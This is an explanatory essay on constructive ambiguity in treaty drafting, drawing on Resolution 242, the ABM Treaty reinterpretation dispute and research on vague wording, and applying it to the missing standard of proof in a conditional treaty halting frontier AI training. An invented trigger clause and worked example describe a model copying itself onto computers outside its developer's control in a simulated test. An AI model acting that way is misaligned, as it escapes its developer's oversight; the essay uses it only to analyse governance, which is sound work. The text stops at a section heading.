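# Constructive ambiguity in arms control treaties and what it would cost an agreement to halt AI training

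## What are constructive ambiguity, a conditional halt and a standard of proof?

Constructive ambiguity is deliberately unclear wording in a treaty or other diplomatic text that lets parties who disagree accept the same text. Diplomats have used it in peace settlements, trade agreements and arms control. It reduces a text's precision, which is how narrowly the text fixes what states must, may or may not do. A treaty can be very precise in one article and loose in the next.

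Negotiators might be tempted to use constructive ambiguity in an agreement to stop training the most capable AI systems, called frontier models, if those systems turn out to be dangerous. Under this kind of commitment, called a conditional halt, training continues until someone finds that a stated condition holds, and then some or all of it stops. States could agree on what counts as danger and who should look for it, but disagree about how strong the evidence must be before anyone has to stop. They could also leave that question out of the text and sign anyway.

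International lawyers call an agreement hard law when it is binding, precise and backed by a body with authority to interpret it, and soft law when it is weaker on one or more of these counts. A halt treaty with that gap might look like hard law, with binding duties and its own inspectors, but be soft on when the halt begins.

According to Byers (2021), in *Still agreeing to disagree*, writers generally attribute the phrase "constructive ambiguity" to Henry Kissinger, US Secretary of State in the 1970s. Kissinger also knew the other side of it. In a passage that Pehar, in *Diplomatic Ambiguity* (2005), quotes, he complained that the Soviet Union used its opponents' own "legitimate" language in a distorted sense and so made Western governments hesitate. What separates the two cases is consent. An essay in YaleGlobal draws the line there: ambiguity can help when all sides of a negotiation agree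 to it, and it is risky when one state practises it alone. (One of the essay's examples of the helpful kind is the Minsk agreement on eastern Ukraine, which did not prevent a far larger war, so consent is evidently not enough.)

Treaty wording is sometimes unclear by accident. Delegates work on complex issues under time pressure, and Byers (2004), in *Agreeing to Disagree*, treats some accidental ambiguity as almost inevitable. Constructive ambiguity requires negotiators to know what they are leaving open. In Pehar's description, one party fixes on one possible meaning of a clause, the other party fixes on another, and each hopes, at least for the time being, that the clause holds enough to satisfy it.

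### Resolution 242

The best-known example is a UN Security Council resolution, not a treaty. In the Six-Day War of June 1967, Israel captured the Sinai Peninsula, the Gaza Strip, the West Bank, East Jerusalem and the Golan Heights. On 22 November the Council unanimously adopted *Resolution 242 (1967)*, which lists "withdrawal of Israel armed forces from territories occupied in the recent conflict" among the principles of a lasting peace. The English text has neither "the" nor "all" before "territories". The French version has "des territoires occupés", and *The Tricky UN Resolution on Middle East Peace*, from the Lebanese news site Naharnet, explains that *des* means "of the". Taken literally, the French requires Israel to leave all the territories, while a partial withdrawal would seem to satisfy the English.

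Neither the English nor the French version takes precedence over the other. Both were then the Council's working languages, and *The Authoritativeness of the English and French Texts of Security Council Resolution* (1977) rejects the idea that the English version prevails because the British wrote the draft in English. It also concludes that the records do not show whether the Council meant withdrawal to be total.

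They do show that everyone in the room knew about the gap. In the UN Security Council's *Official Records, Twenty-Second Year, 1382nd Meeting* (1967), the Indian delegate announces before the vote that India understands the text to mean "all the territories". Lord Caradon, the British sponsor, answers, without contradicting him, that the wording is clear and that all the delegations no doubt have their own "views and interpretations and understandings". After the vote, the Israeli foreign minister, Abba Eban, replies to India that the negotiators left the missing words out deliberately, to avoid prejudicing any party's position. The French delegate then observes that the French text leaves no room for ambiguity.

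India, Mali and Nigeria had proposed a clearer draft that required withdrawal from all the occupied territories, and India had wanted the principles in "clear and unambiguous language". The three did not press it to a vote because, the Nigerian delegate said, the parties to the conflict had not agreed on it even enough to cooperate with the envoy it would have created. Byers cites the French jurist Guy de Lacharrière making a similar point about the two languages. Some delegates would accept only the French version and others only the English, so nothing could have been adopted without the mismatch.

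The vagueness secured a unanimous vote but did not settle how far Israel had to withdraw. In *Resolution 242* (2002), 35 years later, McHugo found the Palestinians still maintaining that the text meant all the territories and the Israeli government, on its websites, that it meant some. McHugo considers the Israeli reading untenable, but it has survived every such argument because no court had the job of choosing between the two. Lynk reports in *Conceived in Law* that the drafters saw the ambiguity as the resolution's strength, while critics saw it as its downfall. An ambiguous clause can come to favor the side that holds the disputed land. In Lynk's view, the most lasting effect of this one was to let Israel claim compliance while keeping the land it valued most.

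### Four ways to leave a point open

Drafters can leave a question unsettled by several devices, which behave differently once a dispute starts.

Negotiators can choose words with two distinct meanings. In English, the phrase on Israeli withdrawal in UN Security Council Resolution 242 can mean withdrawal from all the territories or from only some of them. Each side can say which reading it prefers, and if there were a judge, the judge could choose between them.

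Negotiators can choose a vague word, one that clearly covers some cases but has no exact limit. Resolution 242 also does this in the phrase "secure and recognized boundaries", since nobody can say exactly when a boundary becomes secure. Byers's example is the provision in the 1974 Charter of Economic Rights and Duties of States on what a government owes foreigners when it takes their property. Jorge Castañeda described the solution to that dispute as a formula general and abstract enough to include both positions without deciding anything.

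Negotiators can leave a disputed point out of the text. The 1979 convention against hostage-taking grew out of the 1976 Entebbe crisis, in which Israeli commandos flew into Uganda and freed hostages there. Developed states wanted wide scope to protect their nationals, but developing states feared that "rescue" would become a pretext for invasion. As Byers recounts, the finished convention neither grants nor denies a right to rescue hostages by force on another state's territory. Resolution 242 also left things out. Syria's delegate complained that it set no time limit or method for the Israeli withdrawal.

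Or they can grant discretion by naming a body to decide and leaving it free to use its own judgment. The states that signed the UN Charter did not agree on what counts as a "threat to the peace", but they agreed to give the Security Council the power to determine whether one exists. The Charter does not define the term.

Byers also counts contradiction as a form of intentional ambiguity. In 1975 the UN General Assembly adopted two resolutions on the same day and under the same number. In one it called the Korean armistice indispensable to peace, and in the other it said there could be no durable peace while the armistice stayed as it was. Pehar would not call a sheer contradiction ambiguous, because an ambiguous text is one that a reader can still try to interpret.

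A halt agreement that does not state how strong the evidence must be is a case of silence. Even if the treaty names a body to decide, states can read that silence differently. A state that trusts the body will argue that the omission gives it discretion over the standard. Another can argue that general legal principles supply the standard, and a third that a measure as drastic as a halt requires very strong proof, whatever the body prefers. An express grant of discretion would end these arguments by settling who sets the standard, which silence leaves open.

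### The parts of a trigger clause

The provision that sets off a conditional halt is its trigger clause. Here is an invented one:

> If the Inspectorate finds that a model trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP can copy itself onto computers outside its developer's control, every Party shall, within 72 hours, stop all training runs above 10²⁶ FLOP on its territory for 180 days. The Party that requests the finding bears the burden of proof. The Inspectorate shall decide within 30 days, by the votes of at least six of its nine members. If it reaches no decision in that time, training may continue.

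A floating-point operation (FLOP) is a single step of arithmetic. Training compute, the amount of calculation used to make a model, is usually measured as the total FLOP in its training run.

The condition in this clause is that a model above a certain size can copy itself out. The fact-finder decides whether the condition is met. Here it is an inspectorate, but it could be a court, a board or a single state. The consequence is the 180-day stop. The default rule determines what happens if the parties do nothing or cannot agree, and here it favours training. Drafters can reverse a default. Some sanctions agreements do this with a snapback, in which suspended sanctions return automatically unless a decision stops them, so deadlock restores them.

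The burden of proof determines which side loses if the evidence falls short. In the invented clause, it lies on the state that asks for the halt. The standard of proof is how convincing the evidence must be before the fact-finder may decide that something is so. A burden needs a standard, because otherwise nobody could tell whether it had been met. The ordinary civil rule includes both. As the legal scholar Mike Redmayne puts it in a passage quoted in *Let's Be Clear About Clear and Convincing*, the party with the burden must prove that her case is more probable than not. If the two sides' cases are equally probable, she loses.

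The invented clause has numbers for the compute, the deadline, the length of the halt and the votes, but it has no standard of proof. The voting rule sets how many inspectors must be convinced, but not how convinced each of them must be.

Suppose that testers place a model in a simulated network and it copies itself out in three of twenty attempts. The developer objects that the simulation had a weakness no real data centre would have. After hearing both sides, each of the nine inspectors thinks it about 60 percent likely that the model could do the same outside the simulation. If the clause requires them to think it more likely than not, they must vote for the finding, and training stops within three days. If it requires clear and convincing evidence, they must vote against, and training continues. When the treaty doesn't specify which standard applies, the inspectors can't tell from it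 how to vote, even though they agree completely about the evidence.

### The ladder of standards

National legal systems use a set of standards of proof that lawyers often picture as a ladder. The table below gives their common names, with the American term in brackets where it differs. The figures come from *Legal Standards By The Numbers* (2016), a survey in which 124 American trial judges translated each phrase into a percentage. The last column gives the standard deviation, which measures how widely the judges' answers varied around the average.

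| Standard | Roughly what it asks | Judges' average | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasonable suspicion | Specific grounds to suspect, enough for a brief police stop | 42% | 22.5 |
| Reasonable grounds to believe (probable cause) | More than suspicion, less than "more likely than not" | 50% | 16.6 |
| Balance of probabilities (preponderance of the evidence) | More likely than not | 54% | 5.4 |
| Clear and convincing evidence | Well above "more likely than not" | 73% | 10.6 |
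| Beyond reasonable doubt | Close to certainty | 90% | 7.0 |

Surveys of American judges going back to around 1970 have consistently put "beyond reasonable doubt" at about 90 percent. The figures for lower standards are much less reliable. An earlier survey put reasonable suspicion at 31 percent, eleven points below the newer figure, and the spread is wide enough that two judges given the same facts could easily disagree about whether the police had grounds for a stop. Judges in the newer survey also put probable cause almost level with the balance of probabilities, although in law it is a lower standard. *Weighing Evidence*, the Immigration and Refugee Board of Canada's guide to proof before that tribunal, keeps the two apart, requiring more than mere suspicion for reasonable grounds to believe but less than proof on the balance of probabilities. The survey's percentages are only a rough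 guide, because its judges were a convenience sample recruited at training conferences.

Courts rarely put a number on a standard of proof. The US Supreme Court has called probable cause "incapable of precise definition or quantification into percentages". *Legal Standards By The Numbers* recounts one exception, in which an appeals court in Washington reversed a finding of robbery against a juvenile because the only witness had put her certainty at "seven or eight" out of ten. The court cited an earlier survey of judges to show that this fell short of proof beyond reasonable doubt. A dissenting judge called the attempt to quantify the standard a search for "fool's gold". The International Court of Justice, which hears disputes between states, has no fixed scale of standards either and has worded its standard differently from case to case.

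Behind the ladder is a judgment about mistakes. The worse it is to act wrongly, the more proof the law demands first, which is why prison takes more than a money claim. A little arithmetic makes this exact. Let *p* be the probability that the danger is real, *H* the cost of halting for nothing and *D* the cost of carrying on when the danger is real. Halting is the better bet when *p* × *D* is greater than (1 − *p*) × *H*, which comes to

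*p* > *H* / (*H* + *D*).

If a missed danger is nine times as bad as a needless halt, the threshold is 10 percent, below every average in the table. The threshold rises to 90 percent, the level required for a criminal conviction, if a needless halt is nine times as bad as a missed danger.

Governments that weigh these two mistakes differently will therefore want different standards of proof, even if they share all the same evidence and fully intend to honor the treaty. A state that fears losing its lead in AI will want a high standard, and a state that fears the technology more than it fears its rivals will want a low one. Writing either into the clause could lead a government to refuse to sign. If the clause specifies neither, each government can believe that the halt will begin at about the point it would have chosen. Does leaving out the standard really persuade governments to sign, and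 what problems does it cause them when the evidence arrives?

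## Why does vague wording help states reach agreement, and do they keep vague promises?

Much of the research on treaty wording builds on *The Concept of Legalization* (Abbott, Keohane and colleagues, 2000), which treats the three marks of hard law as separate scales: obligation (how binding a text is), precision, and delegation (how much authority states give a third party, such as a court or an inspectorate, to interpret and apply the rules). An agreement can be high on one scale and low on another. For example, the arms control treaties between the United States and the Soviet Union were binding and precise but delegated very little.

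European competition law has a different mix. The drafters of the Treaty of Rome knew they could not foresee every way firms might rig a market, so they wrote some exact prohibitions, added a general ban on agreements that distort competition, and left the European Court to work out what the ban covered. Over time, judges and officials turned the ban into a detailed body of law. Abbott and colleagues regard vague rules with a strong interpreter as a common and effective answer to uncertainty, and rank them almost as high as law that scores high on all three scales.

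A halt treaty with an inspectorate but no standard of proof would resemble this arrangement, except that it might never build up case law. Competition authorities decide cases regularly, and each decision makes the rule a little clearer. The treaty's inspectors might have no earlier decisions to go on when they face their first real case.

### What exact wording costs

Exact wording makes agreement harder in two ways. It adds contracting costs, meaning the time, expertise and political effort needed to foresee what might happen, agree on what to do about it and persuade legislatures at home to accept the result. These grow with the number of states negotiating and with uncertainty about the future. Exact wording also adds sovereignty costs, the loss of a government's freedom to decide for itself. These are small when a state gives up one particular choice and large when it lets outsiders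 rule on its defence or its leading industry.

A vague clause can look easier to accept at signing. Abbott and colleagues observe that states often settle for softer arrangements where they disagree about the norms and guard their autonomy closely. Guzman (2003) points out that the usual ways of making a promise credible, such as formal treaty status, compulsory dispute settlement and monitoring, all make the consequences of violating it worse. A government that suspects it may one day want to break the promise has a reason to keep these measures weak.

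Vagueness also lets states sign before they know enough to be exact. In the 1985 Vienna Convention on the ozone layer, they accepted binding duties in general language that often only urged them to act. Two years later they agreed on the precise, detailed rules of the Montreal Protocol. A vague first treaty isn't guaranteed to lead to a precise one, however. Abbott and colleagues note that the international regime on whaling stayed at about the same level of legalization even as its substance changed.

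A vague clause can protect or reduce a state's sovereignty, depending on who interprets it. Most international agreements have no strong court or agency behind them, so the states bound by a vague rule mostly interpret it themselves, and no legislature exists to overturn a self-serving reading. Where a strong court or agency does interpret the agreement, vague wording gives it more power. At the 1998 Rome conference on the International Criminal Court, the United States asked for "clear, precise, and specific definitions of each offense" because it wanted to avoid a broad delegation of authority. *The Concept of International Delegation* likewise notes that precision, which makes an agreement more law-like, may also be a sign that states have delegated little.

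Whether governments would welcome a missing standard of proof depends partly on the strength of the inspectorate. If it is weak, each government can expect to apply its own standard. A strong inspectorate could choose the standard itself, and a government that distrusts the inspectors could well prefer the treaty to specify a number.

### Why long-lasting deals are hard to settle

A treaty's expected lifetime also affects how hard states fight over its terms. Earlier theorists of cooperation stressed that states keep agreements when they expect to deal with each other for a long time, because cheating would bring later retaliation. Fearon (1998), in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, accepts this but adds that states must first choose one of many possible agreements. The longer they expect the agreement to last, the more reason they have to hold out for better terms.

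Suppose that two states can choose between two deals. A state gets *x* a year from the deal it prefers and *y* a year from the other, and loses *c* a year while there is no deal. It discounts future payoffs at a yearly rate *r*, so a low *r* means that it cares a lot about later years. Holding out costs it *y* + *c* a year. If its opponent gives in, it gains *x* − *y* every year from then on, which is worth (*x* − *y*)/*r* today. When both states may hold out for some time, each must be exactly indifferent between waiting a little longer and conceding. For that to be so, its opponent must be conceding at a yearly rate of

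*r*(*y* + *c*) / (*x* − *y*).

A lower rate means a longer standoff. The rate falls when states value the future more, and when more depends on which deal wins.

In Fearon's numerical example, *x* is 1, *y* is 0 and *c* is 5 for both states, so winning is worth 20 percent more than getting the worse deal. With a discount rate of 10 percent, the states reach agreement within a year about 63 percent of the time in the model's slowest equilibrium. With a discount rate of 1 percent, the same formula gives about 10 percent.

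Trade and arms talks offer some support for the model. In the Kennedy Round of trade negotiations in the 1960s, governments made the key concessions only when the American negotiators' authority was about to expire. Once satellites could monitor missiles from space, the main obstacles to the SALT I arms agreement were disputes about which weapons would count and what the relative levels would be. In 1955 the US Secretary of State, John Foster Dulles, argued against giving up American bargaining power for little in return, because the Soviet economy could not keep matching US military output indefinitely. Fearon offers these cases as a preliminary assessment and warns of a selection effect. States that expect an agreement to be unenforceable may never bargain seriously, so the talks historians can study will make cheating look like less of an obstacle than it is.

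Vague wording isn't a variable in the model, but it could reduce the gap between *x* and *y* as the negotiators see it. If each government thinks it has a fair chance of getting its own reading later, less depends on the text. Setting *x* at 0.75 and *y* at 0.25 in Fearon's example halves the gap, and the chance of agreement within a year rises from 63 to about 88 percent. That is a real gain, and it would be larger for a treaty meant to last. (States can also lower the stakes by making the deal shorter, and *The Continent of International Law*, Barbara Koremenos's study of how states design agreements, finds that the typical one has an end date.)

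Postponing the disagreement means the states have to settle it while they are trying to enforce the treaty. In the model, each state keeps to the deal because the other would notice a breach and retaliate by ending its own cooperation. Fearon cites Robert Keohane's point that explicit rules help by giving states a common understanding of what counts as a breach. Without that understanding, a state cannot tell a cheat from a partner who reads the clause differently. It may retaliate against an honest partner or let a dishonest one keep cheating.

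In Fearon's account, governments fought so hard over trade agreements because they expected the agreements to bind them. If governments quickly agree to an AI training halt whose trigger is unclear, it may also be because they don't expect the halt to take effect.

### Drafting now or disputing later

Businesses face a similar choice when they write contracts. They can pay lawyers to define exactly what a supplier must do, or they can write "best efforts" and let a court decide if there is a dispute. Exact drafting costs money in every case, while the vague term costs extra only if a dispute arises. If *C* is the cost of drafting the exact term, *q* the probability of a dispute and *L* the extra cost of litigating a vague term, then the vague term is cheaper when

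*q* × *L* < *C*.

The judge also has hindsight. A speed limit defines the forbidden conduct in advance, whereas a ban on reckless driving lets the court consider the road, the weather and the driver afterwards. Abbott and colleagues note that general standards let courts consider particular circumstances but give people less clarity beforehand.

A vague term is a worse choice for the trigger to halt AI training than it first appears. It has some appeal, because the dispute may never happen and exact drafting is difficult when nobody knows what evidence a dangerous model will produce. But *L* is an ordinary legal bill only if both sides will accept a court's ruling. Between states it can be a long standoff, during which training continues or one side stops alone. A dispute is also more likely than it seems when the parties left the clause vague because they already disagreed about it.

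*Self-Enforcing International Agreements and the Limits of Coercion*, by Scott and Stephan, compares states drafting treaties with parties drafting private contracts, who can also choose between enforcing a deal themselves and relying on an outside body. It cites some evidence from contracting that coercive sanctions can crowd out voluntary enforcement. Treaty drafters who do without a court for that reason still need the parties to recognize a breach, so they need clear terms more than businesses that can sue do.

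### How often states choose vague terms

Negotiators in security talks seem to avoid vagueness more than negotiators in some other fields. Koremenos and Hong (2012), in *Explaining Away the Human Rights Dummy*, studied a random sample of 234 international agreements in four fields. The table gives the share whose wording was somewhat or very vague, and the share that involved each of two problems states may face when they cooperate.

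| Field | Agreements | Vague wording | Distribution problem | Coordination problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economics | 103 | 2% | 18% | 30% |
| Environment | 43 | 30% | 19% | 14% |
| Human rights | 41 | 39% | 56% | 5% |
| Security | 47 | 19% | 26% | 45% |

A distribution problem exists when several deals would benefit everyone but the states strongly prefer different ones. A coordination problem, in Koremenos and Hong's strict sense, exists when states must choose exactly the same outcome to gain from cooperating at all. Many human rights agreements involve a distribution problem but no coordination problem. For example, one state may define a child as anyone under 18 and another as anyone under 15, and each can reduce child labour by its own definition. The stricter state would like the other to do more, but it still prefers this to having no agreement. Vague wording lets both sign without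 making either worse off.

Arms control between great powers, by contrast, needs precise wording. If a treaty only required them to "reduce ballistic weapons", a state could comply by cutting almost nothing, and a state that had cut more would wish it had never signed. Coffee producers had the same difficulty when they tried to hold up the world price, because a single country that oversupplied the market could ruin the agreement. They also had to divide the market among themselves, so they needed exact quotas to solve both problems.

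Koremenos (2016) concludes in *(Im)precision and reservations* that the kind of cooperation problem and the number of states involved explain most or all of the difference between human rights and other fields. Differences in governments' capacities may also matter. Kassab (2020), in *Agree to Disagree?*, models environmental negotiations in which countries with unequal capacities bargain over how precise the text will be rather than how much each must do.

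Vagueness can therefore be a sensible choice for states that intend to cooperate. But the figures do not show that it works, because they cover only what negotiators wrote, not what their governments did next. They are also based on the main substantive terms of each agreement as a whole, so a halt treaty with exact compute limits, deadlines and voting rules could count as fairly precise even if its trigger had no standard of proof. The 19 percent figure for security agreements might miss gaps of this kind.

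Koremenos and Hong also cite Koremenos's finding that precise agreements are less likely to delegate dispute settlement to an international body. States that write vague terms apparently often try to compensate by appointing someone to interpret them.

### Whether states keep vague promises

Scholars disagree about how vague wording affects compliance. Some doubt that wording matters much, because they think governments promise only what they already plan to do. Others expect a firm duty to have the most effect, a vague one less, and an omitted one none. *The Language of Compromise in International Agreements* (Linos and Pegram 2016) cites Abram and Antonia Chayes's argument that precise language is more likely to produce compliance than ambiguous language. Fearon cites the Chayeses for the view that scholars have greatly overestimated deliberate cheating. If the Chayeses are right on both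 points, a state may fail to do what its partners expected without intending to break its word.

Linos and Pegram also suggest that a government with limited willingness to comply may concentrate on the duties that outsiders can easily check and cut back on the rest. If an agreement requires it to destroy 1,000 tons of a chemical, everyone can see whether it has done so. If the agreement requires it to destroy "substantial quantities", it can destroy 500 tons and plausibly claim to have complied.

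It is hard to test whether vague wording makes states less likely to keep their promises, because negotiators tend to use it for the most controversial duties. If states neglect those duties, the reason may be the vague wording or that the duties were harder to carry out. Linos and Pegram found an agreement where this problem was much smaller. The Paris Principles are UN guidelines for national human rights institutions, the independent commissions and ombudsmen that monitor how governments treat people. They were drafted at a three-day workshop in Paris in 1991, attended by 50 people from 35 countries, few of whom represented governments. A working group of four wrote the text, and the other participants first saw it on the last day and adopted it without debate. Two years later, the UN General Assembly endorsed it unchanged.

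The drafters didn't have the time or information to reserve firm wording for easy tasks. They knew little about Latin American ombudsmen, for instance, so several typical features of those offices received weak wording or none. Linos and Pegram checked whether the firmly worded features were already easier to implement. Institutions created before 1991 had on average 63 percent of the features that later received firm wording and 64 percent of those that received flexible wording. Experts rated the two groups equally difficult to implement. They rated the firmly worded features as somewhat more important, but the main result held when Linos and Pegram controlled for this.

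The study looked at these institutions in 107 countries and covered 22 features, such as protection from dismissal and the power to hear individual complaints. Among countries that created an institution after the workshop, the estimated probability of adopting a feature was 0.55 if the Principles did not mention it and 0.74 if they firmly recommended it. Recommending a feature in flexible wording made no detectable difference compared with not mentioning it. The gap between unmentioned and firmly recommended features was widest in authoritarian states, where the probabilities were 0.42 and 0.81.

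Linos and Pegram also compared institutions created before and after the workshop:

| Estimated probability of adoption | Firm wording, before → after | Flexible wording, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Democracies | 0.65 → 0.76 | 0.65 → 0.64 |
| Authoritarian states | 0.65 → 0.81 | 0.64 → 0.44 |

Authoritarian governments adopted more of the firmly recommended features and fewer of the others, as we would expect if they were shifting effort toward what outsiders would check. This comparison is weaker than the one above because the countries before and after are different, and only 30 of them were authoritarian. The study also measures only how governments designed their institutions on paper, not how the institutions performed.

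In Chile, politicians used the flexible wording of the Paris Principles much as the theory predicts. While the country was designing the human rights institution it created in 2009, the minister Antonio Viera-Gallo argued that the power to hear individual complaints was not indispensable under the Principles. A UN representative objected that Chile's would be the only such institution in Latin America without it. Chile left the power out, and its leaders could still take pride in following the Principles. Opponents of a strong institution would not have had this argument if the Principles had firmly required the power.

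There was also some evidence against firm wording. Linos and Pegram looked at a dozen countries where they would have expected active institutions but found none. In most of them, civil war, dictatorship or disengagement from the outside world would probably have prevented one whatever the Principles contained. But they found tentative signs that Pakistan, Iran and China might have moved sooner if the firm recommendations had been more flexible. Firm wording may therefore have made joining less attractive to a few states whose participation mattered. The effect involves few countries, but a treaty on frontier AI could hardly work without China.

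### From human rights to security

Linos and Pegram expect firm wording to have at least as large an effect elsewhere. The Paris Principles aren't binding, and a state can't credibly threaten to mistreat its own residents in response to another state mistreating its residents. Binding treaties in fields where states can retaliate ought to have more influence. Linos and Pegram are less confident that their result for flexible wording would apply to agreements that governments negotiated themselves, since negotiating an agreement may make a government more willing to honor even its vague parts.

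In arms control, they expect states with many hostile neighbours to have the strongest reasons to concentrate on firmly worded duties, and perhaps to reduce their other disarmament efforts. Under a halt treaty, a state might build a good compliance record by reporting its data centres on time and admitting inspectors on the agreed dates, but then contest every finding of danger that would require it to stop.

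Security research is more mixed on whether clear wording improves compliance. Koremenos and Hong describe a study by James Morrow of compliance with agreements on prisoners of war. Morrow found that the clarity of the law affected compliance when at least one side had not ratified the relevant treaty, but had no discernible effect when both had. Ratification may therefore partly substitute for clear wording, which would help a vague halt treaty that both rivals had ratified. However, rules on prisoners apply to armies' conduct throughout a war, while a halt might depend on a single disputed finding.

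Almost all of this research concerns the wording of duties, whereas a missing standard of proof is a gap in the condition that triggers a duty. Linos and Pegram class conditional duties as flexible because states can argue about whether the condition holds. By that definition, even a carefully drafted conditional halt is flexible, although stating the standard of proof would leave states less to argue about. Koremenos (2011) distinguishes vague wording from leaving out whole design elements, such as provisions for punishment, and notes that few scholars had considered such omissions. The Paris study includes omitted features, which fared no worse than vaguely worded ones, but leaving a safeguard out of a list of recommendations differs from leaving the standard of proof out of the condition that triggers a binding duty.

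Koremenos and Hong's distinction between distribution and coordination problems probably carries over best to a halt on AI training. States would have a distribution problem because they would disagree about where to set the standard of proof. They would also have a coordination problem because a state that stopped training while its rival continued could end up worse off than with no treaty. If every state accepted the decisions of a single fact-finder, they would all stop together, which could solve the coordination problem without a written standard. But if each state can reject a finding by appealing to its own idea of sufficient proof, the treaty has the same problem as one that only tells two nuclear powers to reduce their missiles.

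## What happened when arms control treaties left key terms open?

Arms control treaties are mostly exact. When the United States and the Soviet Union limited their missile defences in 1972, they agreed that each permitted site could have a radius of up to 150 kilometres and hold up to 100 interceptors. The treaty was less exact about technology that nobody had built yet, and thirteen years later the two countries were arguing over whether it banned lasers in space. Two later agreements led to similar disputes, one over coded radio signals from missiles and the other over the meaning of "nuclear explosion".

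### Lasers and the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty

An anti-ballistic missile (ABM) system shoots down incoming nuclear missiles. The United States and the Soviet Union worried that if one built a national defence, the other would build more missiles to overwhelm it. The *Treaty on the Limitation of Anti-Ballistic Missile Systems* (1972) limited each country to two small sites, and they cut this to one in 1974. They also promised in Article V not to "develop, test, or deploy" ABM systems or components at sea, in the air, in space or on mobile land platforms.

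Whether this applied to a laser in space depended on the definition of an ABM system. Article II defines it by its purpose, stopping strategic (long-range) ballistic missiles in flight, and then describes it as "currently consisting of" interceptor missiles, launchers and radars. Lasers are not on the list. The delegations dealt with them in Agreed Statement D, one of the *Agreed Statements, Common Understandings, and Unilateral Statements* (1972) that accompany the treaty. It says that specific limits on any future ABM systems "based on other physical principles" would be "subject to discussion" and agreement.

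This vagueness arose because President Nixon wanted to ban all mobile defences, including kinds not yet invented, but the United States also wanted to keep testing fixed, ground-based lasers in a secret programme. Its negotiators were not allowed to discuss which technologies they had in mind. The Soviet negotiators asked how they could limit systems that nobody would specify, and they worried that a broad phrase might also cover their air defences. The two sides reached an oral understanding on mobile systems, and in September 1971 Viktor Karpov of the Soviet delegation confirmed that the ban on them applied to "any type of present or future components". They postponed specific limits on fixed systems and agreed not to deploy exotic ones in the meantime.

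The treaty's openness about the future also helped Nixon hold his own government together, because some officials could see it as permanent and others as a pause. *The Purposes of Arms Control* (Maurer, 2018) recounts that the State Department and the arms control agency thought missile defences were dangerous in principle and wanted permanent limits. Defense Department leaders thought the United States would eventually build better defences than the Soviet Union, but Congress was reluctant to pay for them. In 1969 the first phase of an American system had survived in the Senate only on the vice president's tie-breaking vote. Strict limits would hold the Soviets back while American research continued, and the treaty allowed research short of testing. It also gave each side a right to withdraw, which the Pentagon and White House staff had insisted on.

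The dispute came after President Reagan announced the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), a large research programme on missile defence, in March 1983. On 6 October 1985 his national security adviser, Robert McFarlane, said on a Sunday talk show that the treaty allowed developing and testing exotic systems. The State Department's legal adviser, Abraham Sofaer, had reached this view after two and a half weeks of study in which he consulted only one of the treaty's American negotiators.

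In this "broad" reading, the list in Article II is complete. An ABM system then means interceptors, launchers and radars of the 1972 type, and Article V does not apply to a space laser. Only Agreed Statement D applies, and it restricts deployment but not development or testing. *ABM Treaty Interpretation* (1987) contains the best textual argument for this reading. If Article II covered future systems, then Article III, which forbids every deployment it does not expressly permit, would already have banned deploying them, and Statement D would have been superfluous. Article V also bans launchers that reload rapidly but does not mention lasers, which can fire continuously. We would expect that omission if the drafters had been thinking only of missiles.

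Defenders of the original, "narrow" reading had good answers. Statement D calls the future devices "ABM systems", the same term Article V uses. It also gives a test for which devices count, those "capable of substituting for" the familiar components. The delegations had agreed on the statement before they finished Article III, so it was not superfluous when they wrote it.

The treaty's history also weighed against Sofaer's reading. In December 1971 a Soviet negotiator had suggested introducing the list with "consisting of". The American Raymond Garthoff added "currently", explaining that there could be future systems, and the Soviet negotiators told him that accepting the word had caused difficulty in their delegation. In the 1972 Senate hearings the Secretary of Defense wrote that the ban on space-based systems applied to lasers, and Senator James Buckley opposed the treaty for that reason.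 According to *Constitutional Bait and Switch* (Koplow, 1989), most of the senior American negotiators denounced the new reading.

The negotiators had settled the question of space lasers but left open a related question about fixed systems. Lawyers later used that opening to dispute what had been agreed about space lasers. Reagan openly explained the motive at a press conference quoted by the National Security Archive, a research institute that publishes declassified records, saying that the narrow reading had become a problem as SDI progressed.

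The administration maintained that the broad reading was legally correct but said that, as a matter of policy, SDI would follow the narrow one for the time being. The claim therefore gave it little immediate freedom, and it made other negotiations harder. The Soviet Union refused to sign an agreement on cutting long-range missiles until the two sides settled the treaty's meaning, and dropped this demand only in September 1989. The Los Angeles Times' *The Reykjavik Summit* (1986) linked the split between Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev at their October 1986 meeting to the same dispute.

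In the defence act for 1988 and 1989, Congress limited SDI spending to a published list of tests, all of which both it and the administration considered lawful under the narrow reading. As Koplow notes, the act did not state that the narrow reading was correct. This omission was a compromise with the White House, and it helped Congress restrict testing without settling what the treaty meant.

### The Senate's condition

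The US Senate must consent to treaties by a two-thirds vote, and senators had voted for the ABM Treaty after officials explained it to them. In March 1987 Sofaer testified that the Senate consents to the treaty itself, "irrespective of the explanations" it receives. He and the White House later refined this position, saying that an official's explanation would bind later presidents only if the Senate had generally understood it, the explanation had been clearly intended, and the Senate had relied on it.

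Senators saw that they might have to write every important explanation of a treaty, perhaps hundreds, into their formal consent, or else read the entire secret negotiating record to check what officials told them. They responded in 1988, when Reagan needed their consent to the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, by voting 72 to 27 to attach a condition associated with Senator Joseph Biden. The condition required the United States to interpret the treaty according to the understanding that the president and the Senate shared at the time of consent, based partly on what officials had told the Senate. A president could adopt a different interpretation only with the Senate's consent to a new treaty or protocol, or through a statute.

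Reagan ratified the treaty and then wrote to the Senate that he could not accept any reduction in the president's constitutional powers. Senator Robert Byrd replied that Reagan had already accepted the condition by exchanging the instruments of ratification. Koplow describes the result as an impasse over the principle.

The condition bound only the United States, and the Senate did not plan to convey its terms officially to Moscow. If a president wins votes for a vague treaty by explaining it in a way that suits the Senate, such a condition holds later presidents to that explanation, but the other government never agreed to it. An American promise to the Senate about when an AI training halt would begin might therefore make the US position firmer without bringing China's closer to it.

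The ABM Treaty survived the dispute, and the Clinton administration returned to the narrow reading in 1993. Another gap then became more important. The treaty limited defences against "strategic" missiles but did not define exactly where these ended and shorter-range missiles began. The United States, Russia and three other former Soviet republics spent years negotiating a boundary. In 1997 they signed separate statements on lower-velocity and higher-velocity defences and agreed to exchange information about their programmes every year, according to the Acronym Institute, a British disarmament group. The statements never took effect. In December 2001 President George W. Bush announced that the United States would withdraw. He did not need to reinterpret the treaty to do so, because it let each party withdraw on six months' notice if it judged that "extraordinary events" had endangered its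 supreme interests.

### Encrypted signals and SALT II

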